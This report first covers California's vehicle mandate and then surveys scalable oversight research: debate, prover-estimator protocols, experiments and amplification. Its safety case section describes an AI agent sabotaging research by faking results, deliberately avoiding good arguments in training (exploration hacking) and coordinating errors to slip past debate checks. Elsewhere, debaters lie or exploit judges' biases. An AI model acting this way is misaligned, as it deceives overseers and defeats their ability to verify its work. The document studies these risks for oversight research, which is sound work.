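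In the same document, the board called the programme "a huge success" for air quality. Carmakers placed over 4,000 battery cars in California between 1998 and 2003, which was a useful trial but a tiny share of the market. The air-quality benefits came mostly from the petrol cars.

The credits did encourage some development. Toyota built the Prius hybrid with nickel-metal hydride cells that Matsushita already made for electronics. Eisler reports that even these failed unexpectedly until an engineer found that metal dust and lint were contaminating them at the factory. He thinks Toyota designed the Prius partly to deal with California's rule and Ovonic's patents. American fuel-economy rules and international climate talks also influenced the company.

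### Did the rule produce the battery?

General Motors' Impact prototype came before the mandate and inspired it. Legal Planet (2024), a law-school blog, says the mandate may have led to the production version, the EV1, though it may only have helped to keep an existing project going.

The patent evidence is suggestive. *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies* (Sierzchula and Nemet, 2015) examined the 21 largest carmakers from 1991 to 2013 and concluded that patents can help to judge such a policy if researchers look at the industry worldwide. But the study mainly asked whether patents are a good measure, and worldwide data also reflect responses to other countries' rules and to oil prices. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found a link between tighter standards and clean patenting, but those standards were fuel-economy and greenhouse gas limits, not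 California's sales requirement. They also found no sign that the limits reduced patenting on conventional engines.

The most important invention, the lithium-ion battery, originated outside California's rule. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, developed an early rechargeable lithium battery in the 1970s, when high oil prices had revived interest in electric cars. John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better material for one electrode in 1980, and Akira Yoshino built a practical lithium-ion prototype in Japan in 1985. Sony began selling the battery in 1991, and camcorder makers were early customers. California's rule could not have caused work finished before 1990, and Sony was not trying to sell batteries to carmakers.

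Electronics companies then paid for much of the development. Camcorder and laptop buyers will pay a high price per kilowatt-hour because their devices need so little energy. At $1,000 per kilowatt-hour, a laptop with a 0.05-kilowatt-hour battery needs $50 worth of cells, while a car with a 30-kilowatt-hour battery needs $30,000 worth. Manufacturers could therefore learn to make the cells cheaply and reliably long before an ordinary driver could afford enough of them to power a car. Tesla's first car, which went on sale in 2008, used nearly 7,000 small cells of the kind found in laptops.

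The rule did more to advance electric cars than their batteries. Alan Cocconi, an engineer who designed electronics for the Impact, later founded a company whose electric sports car helped inspire Tesla. Tesla earned money by selling credits under California's programme to carmakers that had too few. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla's first profitable quarter, these sales brought in about $68 million, against a profit of $11 million. The rule helped keep people and money in the field, so somebody was ready to use lithium-ion batteries in cars once the batteries were good enough.

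As the technology improved, carmakers also fought the rule less. Of the 167 comments that individual companies submitted on the 2003 changes, 87 were defensive. In 2012 only 7 of 151 were, even though the board was making the rule stricter.

### The rule in late 2026

In 2022 the board went much further, requiring all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. California needs an EPA waiver to set its own vehicle standards, and the Biden administration granted one for this rule in December 2024. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, a law for overturning recent agency rules, although both the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had said that these waivers were not rules. President Trump signed the measure in June. California and other states sued, and Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More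 California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress* describes the case as still unresolved in 2026.

On 12 June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, including those behind the programme that the board adopted in 2012, and California sued again. On 2 September a federal judge in Washington issued a preliminary injunction and ordered the EPA to restore the waivers' former status (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*). In October California asked a federal judge to void the EPA's moves permanently (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). Two weeks later the administration urged the federal appeals court to let its plan go ahead (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

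For now, California cannot carry out the 2035 phase-out but is still enforcing its earlier standards. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* explains that the earlier standards may stop carmakers from going backwards but won't force further cuts in greenhouse gases. Los Angeles Times' *Trump rolls back fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that a federal regulation published on 30 September lowered the average fuel economy required by 2031 from 50.4 to 34.5 miles per gallon and again challenged California's authority. Carmakers now have good reason to doubt that the 2035 rule will take effect, though this time the technology is already on sale.

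### A failed mandate and an early one

Both mandates failed to meet their own deadlines. In hindsight, California's looks early, because zero-emission cars became practical and the board kept the programme going until they did. The cellulosic mandate still looks like a failure. Its targets have expired, the main plants have closed, and refiners meet what is left of the requirement mostly with landfill gas and similar fuels. If somebody eventually makes cheap ethanol from straw, people may call that mandate early too. Because the label can change later, it is not much use to a legislator choosing a deadline.

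A more useful question is who else would pay to improve the missing technology. In 1990, board staff correctly predicted that electronics companies would keep improving batteries whatever California did, but they were wrong by more than a decade about when this would make electric cars competitive. Cellulosic ethanol had no small market, as batteries had in camcorders, where customers would pay a high price for an early version. Its producers had to compete with maize ethanol and petrol from the start, and they depended almost entirely on subsidies and the mandate to cover the cost of their mistakes.

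## Debate: what has been demonstrated, and on what tasks

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method at OpenAI. Two AI systems debate before a judge, which can be a person or a smaller model, and the verdict is used to train the debaters.

Researchers have tried debate on handwritten digits, reading comprehension, exam questions, programming problems and logic puzzles. It has helped most clearly when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. Results have been mixed when the judge could see the whole problem. Few of the experiments used debate to train a model, which was its original purpose.

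### How the method works

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense.

In training, a developer runs debates on many questions and adjusts the systems to win more often. Each system faces an opponent that is also improving, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and using it to judge most debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate, having learned to give answers that would survive a challenge.

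The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a system does best by telling the truth, even on questions the judge could never have answered. The intuition is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to show whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

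### A short debate over a hidden passage

In many experiments, the debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot. They can quote from it, and software confirms that the quotations are genuine. Here is an invented example.

The passage is a 5,000-word story about a lighthouse, and the question is why the lamp went out. Alice says the keeper ran out of oil, and quotes a line where he picks up an almost empty tin. Bob says the keeper put the lamp out on purpose, and quotes a line where he fills a lamp that morning. Alice replies that this was the small lamp in the kitchen. Bob then quotes the next sentence, where the keeper comes down from the tower with the funnel still in his hand. The judge decides the keeper must have filled the tower lamp, and Bob wins.

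The judge has read only a few dozen words of the story. Alice's lie committed her to a claim about which lamp the keeper had filled, and one sentence from the story was enough to contradict it. If the story had never mentioned the tower, Bob could have been right but had nothing to quote. A judge with a copy of the story could have looked for the lamp without help. Tests like this mostly measure whether two competing advocates will show the judge the relevant evidence.

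### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues supported their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. A judge that can do only quick calculations can answer only easy questions on its own. If one AI system offers it a solution, it can also handle problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes.

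In symbols, Alice can win with a true answer to question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Alice can make a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts her answer.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of a million.

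This works because Bob always knows which half to attack, but he can only know this if he can count the primes himself. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to come close to the proof's limit.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

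### When nobody can find the lie

The most serious theoretical objection is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can find, even though both know it is there.

Suppose somebody multiplies two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A computer can quickly show that the result is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Only one of her ten statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice can then divide that range into ten smaller ones.

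In this case, lying is easier than refuting the lie, so the central claim fails. The example is artificial, but a long research report could have a similar problem. A reviewer may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong and still not know which of a thousand steps contains the error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replied with a protocol that gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the false one. He only gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and they examine that claim in the next round. In simplified form, she earns

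reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

where direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and truth is 1 or 0.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns Alice nothing on average. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, so he can say that her conclusion is certainly wrong, and she no longer benefits from an error that nobody can find.

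The protocol also makes an honest prover's task harder, because Bob can reject a good argument by slightly doubting many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

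Stability matters a great deal in practice because, with d levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ = 100. An advantage that small would probably be hard to detect in training. The limit on Bob's computing also rises roughly eightfold with each extra claim he has to consider at once, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

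When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's answer even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. Their work is a mathematical result. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who joined the project found and fixed. The corrected version is from July 2026.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

The 2018 proposal included one experiment with AI debaters. Both debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image-recognition network. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not falsify. When shown six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it picked the honest debater 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2%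 and 85.2%.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone and between two in the debate. The test was strict, however, because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies. The liar had to name a digit at the start, and when Irving and colleagues dropped this rule, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%. The players were not trained to debate. They chose their moves with a search program that could query the judge directly.

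Researchers then moved to reading comprehension, mostly using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with human debaters, longer exchanges and judges who could not see the passage. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

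Consultancy was a fairly weak baseline in this work because the experimenters often told the adviser to defend a wrong answer. A judge who always trusted the adviser would be right only half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from finding evidence.

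Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of problems, with nine tasks that included reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Weaker language models stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser had to defend an answer chosen at random. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the judge could not see the passage and gave mixed results on the others.

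### Code and logic: the first objection did most of the work

Elasky and colleagues studied tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and giving its reasons. A weaker model, the judge, then had to label the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. This baseline was fairer than in earlier work because no model was forced to defend an answer it had not chosen.

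The accuracy figures are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
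| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The first result in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

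In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure of debate. In the success, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. The judge accepted the program when working alone. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5, and changed its verdict.

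In the failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge replied that the code handled n = 0 separately, but it did not. A debater can show a judge the decisive fact and still lose, so Bob's winning move in the lighthouse story would not have helped with this judge either.

The critic's opening message accounted for nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later replies, the score barely changed in the pairs where debate had helped, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. This result is promising for inexpensive checks on AI-written code, but it does little to support the theory that debate gets its power from a long exchange that narrows a big disagreement down to a small one. Here the judge mostly adopted the opinion of a better-informed critic, and its score was within about three points of the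 critic's.

### Exam questions: debate did no better than a coin toss

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which the two AI advisers try to settle their disagreement together. The advisers look for the "crux", the specific point that divides them, and may change their positions. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, used 620 multiple-choice questions from three sets of expert-level exams. The researchers kept only questions that exactly one adviser had answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

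| Who chose the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after independent advice from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after the collaborative protocol | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On every question, one of the two advisers was right, so a judge could have scored 50% by tossing a coin between their answers. Debate was therefore no better than chance at helping the judge choose between them, and reading two independent explanations worked better. The collaborative protocol did best on average among the methods that used a judge. Always trusting the better adviser would have done slightly better, but in practice a supervisor might not know which adviser that was.

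The judge also had very little to do in the collaborative version, because the advisers agreed at least 96% of the time and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted nearly every answer they agreed on, right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say that both protocols are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Honesty is a large assumption for an oversight method, since debate was meant to work even when one side would gain by lying.

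Debate may work better with stronger judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges by how well they did alone. The weakest group did about 6 points better with collaboration than with debate, while the two stronger groups did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate failed with some of their weakest judges. If this pattern holds, debate is least useful where the gap between the judge and the debaters is largest, although neither study tested enough models to be sure.

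### What "small-scale" covers

The experiments differ from real supervision in several ways, and a larger experiment would not necessarily fix all of them.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on code and logic because they could check the results against known answers and so measure accuracy. But a supervisor would want debate mainly for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a research plan is sound. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate would also help with research plans.

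The judges were weak in artificial ways. In the digit and reading experiments, the judge lacked information that any competent person could have used. A real supervisor might have all the information but be unable to follow it. Using a smaller model as the judge comes closer to that situation, but small models and human experts make different mistakes. Someone overseeing an advanced system may be better than GPT-4o-mini at checking a quotation and worse at following thousands of lines of code.

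The tasks were also short. Jiang and colleagues allowed five turns on a multiple-choice question, and Elasky and colleagues allowed two rounds on a single solution. By contrast, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have considered using debate to supervise an AI agent on projects that would take a person 5 to 15 days. In projects that long, an agent's mistakes might be spread over many files and experiments, and each step might look reasonable on its own.

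### Training with debate

The largest gap in the evidence is on training. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to win debates and found that this made judges more accurate, but they used passages hidden from the judges. The two 2026 studies only measured how well judges did with existing models. Elasky and colleagues warn that training on better labels does not guarantee a better model. They also say that later replies, which added nothing in their tests, might become useful once models had practised debating.

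Training could also make debate worse, because it would reward models for finding weaknesses in the judge that they otherwise have little reason to look for. If a judge tends to believe confident statements, for instance, the debaters will learn to sound confident. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what they already thought. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks at a research meeting, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge.

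Another worry from 2018 is that training might be unstable. Two systems could learn to be honest, forget how to rebut lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start losing to dishonest arguments.

None of these papers documents the use of debate to train a production model, meaning one that a company offers to customers. Companies do not publish everything about how they train their models, so one may have tried debate privately. But a regulator could not determine from the published work what it costs to train a production model with debate, how often the training fails or whether it makes the model more honest.

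The theory also comes from a small group. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal, both of the later theoretical papers discussed here, and the UK institute's safety argument. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, describes him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they considered in detail is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre that its developers reset after each project. The argument has four main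 claims:

| Claim | What a developer would have to show | Main gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate well | Training found the best strategies, and the agent is not avoiding some of them on purpose | No reliable way to detect deliberate avoidance |
| Good debating leads to correct answers | The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, and judges have few systematic biases | Stability unproven; little known about judges' errors on such questions |
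| The agent stays honest in use | Developers keep testing its work through debate and retraining it | Works only if single mistakes are tolerable |
| Its remaining mistakes cannot cause a disaster | Serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with | Needs a detailed study of possible attacks |

The first gap is known as exploration hacking. A model might deliberately avoid a good counterargument during training so that its developers never reward that kind of argument. The model would stop improving, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it had learned to debate as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, including examining the model's internal workings, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

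The fourth claim depends on the agent making fewer errors than serious sabotage would need. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 10,000 actions on a project and that serious sabotage would need at least 50 bad ones. If debate keeps the error rate to 0.1%, the agent will take about 10 bad actions, well below 50. At 1% it will take about 100, and the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues make the cautious assumption that the agent will use every error as harmfully as it can. Even so, the calculation works only if the agent cannot coordinate its errors across projects.

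No published experiment comes close to measuring an error rate like this. In the collaborative study, judges were wrong about half the time after a debate, although Jiang and colleagues had chosen questions on which the advisers disagreed. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique by specialists in conventional safety engineering, objects that safety cases for AI alignment in general tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism because it covers training and requires continued checks during use.

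### Debate on the maturity scale

The simple form of debate has reached the second step on the maturity scale used for the other cases, a laboratory demonstration. It has worked with hidden passages and with some combinations of models on code and logic, under conditions the experimenters chose. The prover-estimator protocol has a mathematical proof but is still at the first step, an idea.

To reach the third step, a prototype tested in real conditions, a developer would have to use debate to train a capable model on work that people need done, then independently measure how often the judges were wrong. A single AI critique is probably closer to this step, because researchers have found that AI-written critiques help people catch errors in AI-written code. But it leaves out the long exchange that is supposed to let a judge supervise systems far more capable than itself.

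## Amplification: toy problems, book summaries and partial descendants

In amplification, AI systems help a person instead of competing to persuade a judge, as they do in debate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the best-known version, iterated amplification, at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It adds a training step in which the system learns to give, on its own, the answer that the person reached with its help.

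The 2018 experiments used small mathematical problems, with a computer program in place of the person. Researchers have since tried parts of the method on novels, film reviews and exam questions, and AI companies use several techniques that resemble parts of it.

### How the method works

One cycle has five steps:

1. A person receives a question and writes easier subquestions that would help to answer it.
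2. Separate copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to go straight from the original question to the combined answer, without any splitting.
5. The improved model becomes the assistant, and the cycle starts again.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can split slightly harder questions into ones the model can already answer, and the range of questions it can answer keeps growing. As in the plan for debate, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data in the person's place.

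The model has no outside standard to check its answers against, such as who won a game of Go. A good answer is whatever the person would put together from the parts. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn the person's values along with the facts.

### An example with two levels of splitting

Their example of a realistic use is choosing between two public transport designs. Suppose a city is deciding between a tram line and bus lanes. The figures here are invented.

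| First split | Second split | Tram | Bus lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over 30 years | Construction | £600 million | £150 million |
| | Running costs per year | £10 million | £20 million |
| Passengers per day | Capacity | 60,000 | 35,000 |
| | Demand | 50,000 | 45,000 |

The tram costs 600 + 30 × 10 = £900 million, and the bus lanes cost 150 + 30 × 20 = £750 million. Each design carries the smaller of its capacity and its demand, so the tram carries 50,000 people a day and the buses 35,000. The person then decides whether carrying 15,000 more passengers a day is worth another £150 million.

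The two splits happen in different rounds of training. In an early round, the person asks for the construction and running costs and adds them up. The model learns to give the 30-year cost directly, so in a later round the person can ask for it as a single subquestion.

This saves work, but a person who sees only the model's total may never notice a mistake in it. For example, if the tram would really cost £20 million a year to run, its total is £1,200 million and the gap between the designs is £450 million.

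The example involves seven answers: four at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the final answer needs every step. Then it is right with probability

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

Splitting each bottom question in two makes 15 steps and reduces the figure to 46%. Another level makes 31 steps and reduces it to 20%. If each step is right 99% of the time, the three figures are 93%, 86% and 73%. In real problems, the final answer can often still be right when a step is wrong. For example, a small mistake about costs may not change which design is better.

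The research group EleutherAI found a similar decline when it tested the language model GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. When the model worked one step at a time, its accuracy fell from 66% to 39% to 17% as the nesting went from one level to three. When it had to answer directly, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem into steps helped at every level, but errors still built up.

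### Five toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the full cycle on five tasks. The model had to:

- follow an item through repeated uses of the same shuffle
- work out a variable from a chain of definitions
- add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern
- find the shortest path through a network
- find which label belonged to a point's part of a network

All of these problems split cleanly into smaller ones. For example, to find where an item ends up after 40 shuffles, the model can find its position after 20 and then work out where 20 more would take it.

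A hand-written algorithm split the questions and combined the answers, which a person would do in the full method. The algorithm also received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, so those answers could not introduce mistakes.

The model learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. The smaller number matters because human help would be expensive. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

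The experiments showed that the cycle can be stable even though the model learns from answers it helped to produce. They did not test human supervision. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

### Summarising books

Three years later another OpenAI team, which included Christiano, tried a much messier task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Software cut each book into passages and the model summarised them. The software then joined about a dozen summaries for the model to summarise again, and this repeated until one summary covered the book.

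People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. At the higher levels they compared each attempt with the shorter summaries below it, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would have cost over 50 times as much without this shortcut.

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

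Ratings were lower for whole books than for any of the separate steps, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Training at every level brought no clear benefit over training only on the opening passages of books and on combining them once.

Wu and colleagues described their system as a specific form of iterated amplification, but it lacked two parts of the method. Software split each book by length alone, and nobody trained a model to summarize a whole book directly, which would have required a model that could read far more text at once. Current models can read a whole novel, so the task no longer has to be split to fit a model's input limit.

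### People who each see one part

The non-profit Ought tested the idea with people in place of AI systems. Ought (2018) described two tools for this: Mosaic, for questions that people split into further questions, and Relay, for problems they tackle in other ways. In one relay experiment, people took short turns working on maths and programming problems. A participant recalled in a discussion of *solving math problems by relay* that one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

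Ought (2020) then asked whether people could judge an argument if each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations against the claim. The method accepted a claim only if the judges collectively accepted every step.

Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations, and 69% when the argument also included smaller claims. With the longest arguments, the method accepted one of 25 false claims but only 10 of 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

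### Splitting and critique since 2025

Recent experiments have often reversed the roles, so that the AI system splits the question and people answer some of the parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine parts and answer them. People took over the parts where the model's confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results.

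Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone on questions about long stories, 18 points higher on a set of very difficult academic questions and 10 points higher on factual searches. It was about 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions and no higher on any of three tests of spotting deception. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight sets, so a few answers could change them considerably. On the story questions, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so most of the gain probably came from the model's own answers.

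The deception tests used conversations in which an AI system might be hiding something. They failed because the model generated questions about the topic, such as whether the gardening advice was sound, but never about whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

An overlapping team changed the method so that the model had to explain how each part served the overall aim. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. With this help, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that the model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36% to 22%. People agreed with the model more often when it was right but corrected it less often when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a supervisor needs. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96%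 of the parts. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish cause.

Another line of work repeats criticism instead of splitting the task. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer exam questions, critique pairs of answers, critique pairs of those critiques, and then critique pairs of the resulting critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%. The last critique takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers scored 86%. A fair estimate of the gain from critiquing is therefore about 8 points, rather than the 28-point gain over a single answer.

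People working alone were 44% accurate on harder mathematics questions. When an AI model wrote the earlier answers and critiques, their accuracy rose to 70% after two rounds of criticism, then fell to 66% after a third. The AI models were weak at criticising critiques.

Recursive reward modelling, a close relative of amplification, came from DeepMind. It builds on reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as a system learning what people want from their feedback. People train the first assistant without AI help. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), each trained assistant then helps them give feedback on a successor that does harder work. People grade the successor's work but don't have to produce it themselves.

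Both methods depend on each generation helping to supervise a stronger one. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports that Joshua Engels and colleagues studied such chains in four games. Success rates fell below 52% when the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

### Problems that do not split

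Some problems may not divide into parts that people can check separately. Wu and colleagues found an example in *Pride and Prejudice*, where a man asks for a woman's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model, working from a short passage, wrote that he had proposed marriage. Mystery novels are harder still, because an early detail may seem unimportant until the end of the book.

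Ought's judges had the same difficulty. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were adults, but no short quotation did.

Even a sensible split of a task may leave the hardest part intact. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that somebody still has to judge how much a particular experiment matters, and experts may disagree. The answers to the parts can also be wrong together. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have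 no satisfactory way to combine answers that may share errors.

Christiano and colleagues had replied in advance to part of this objection. A split doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn from a team of copies that does even slightly better than one copy. The copies can work one after another, so a task that people could not divide up and do in parallel may still be suitable. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies trained only to answer the question don't have. The final model doesn't have to use the split, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

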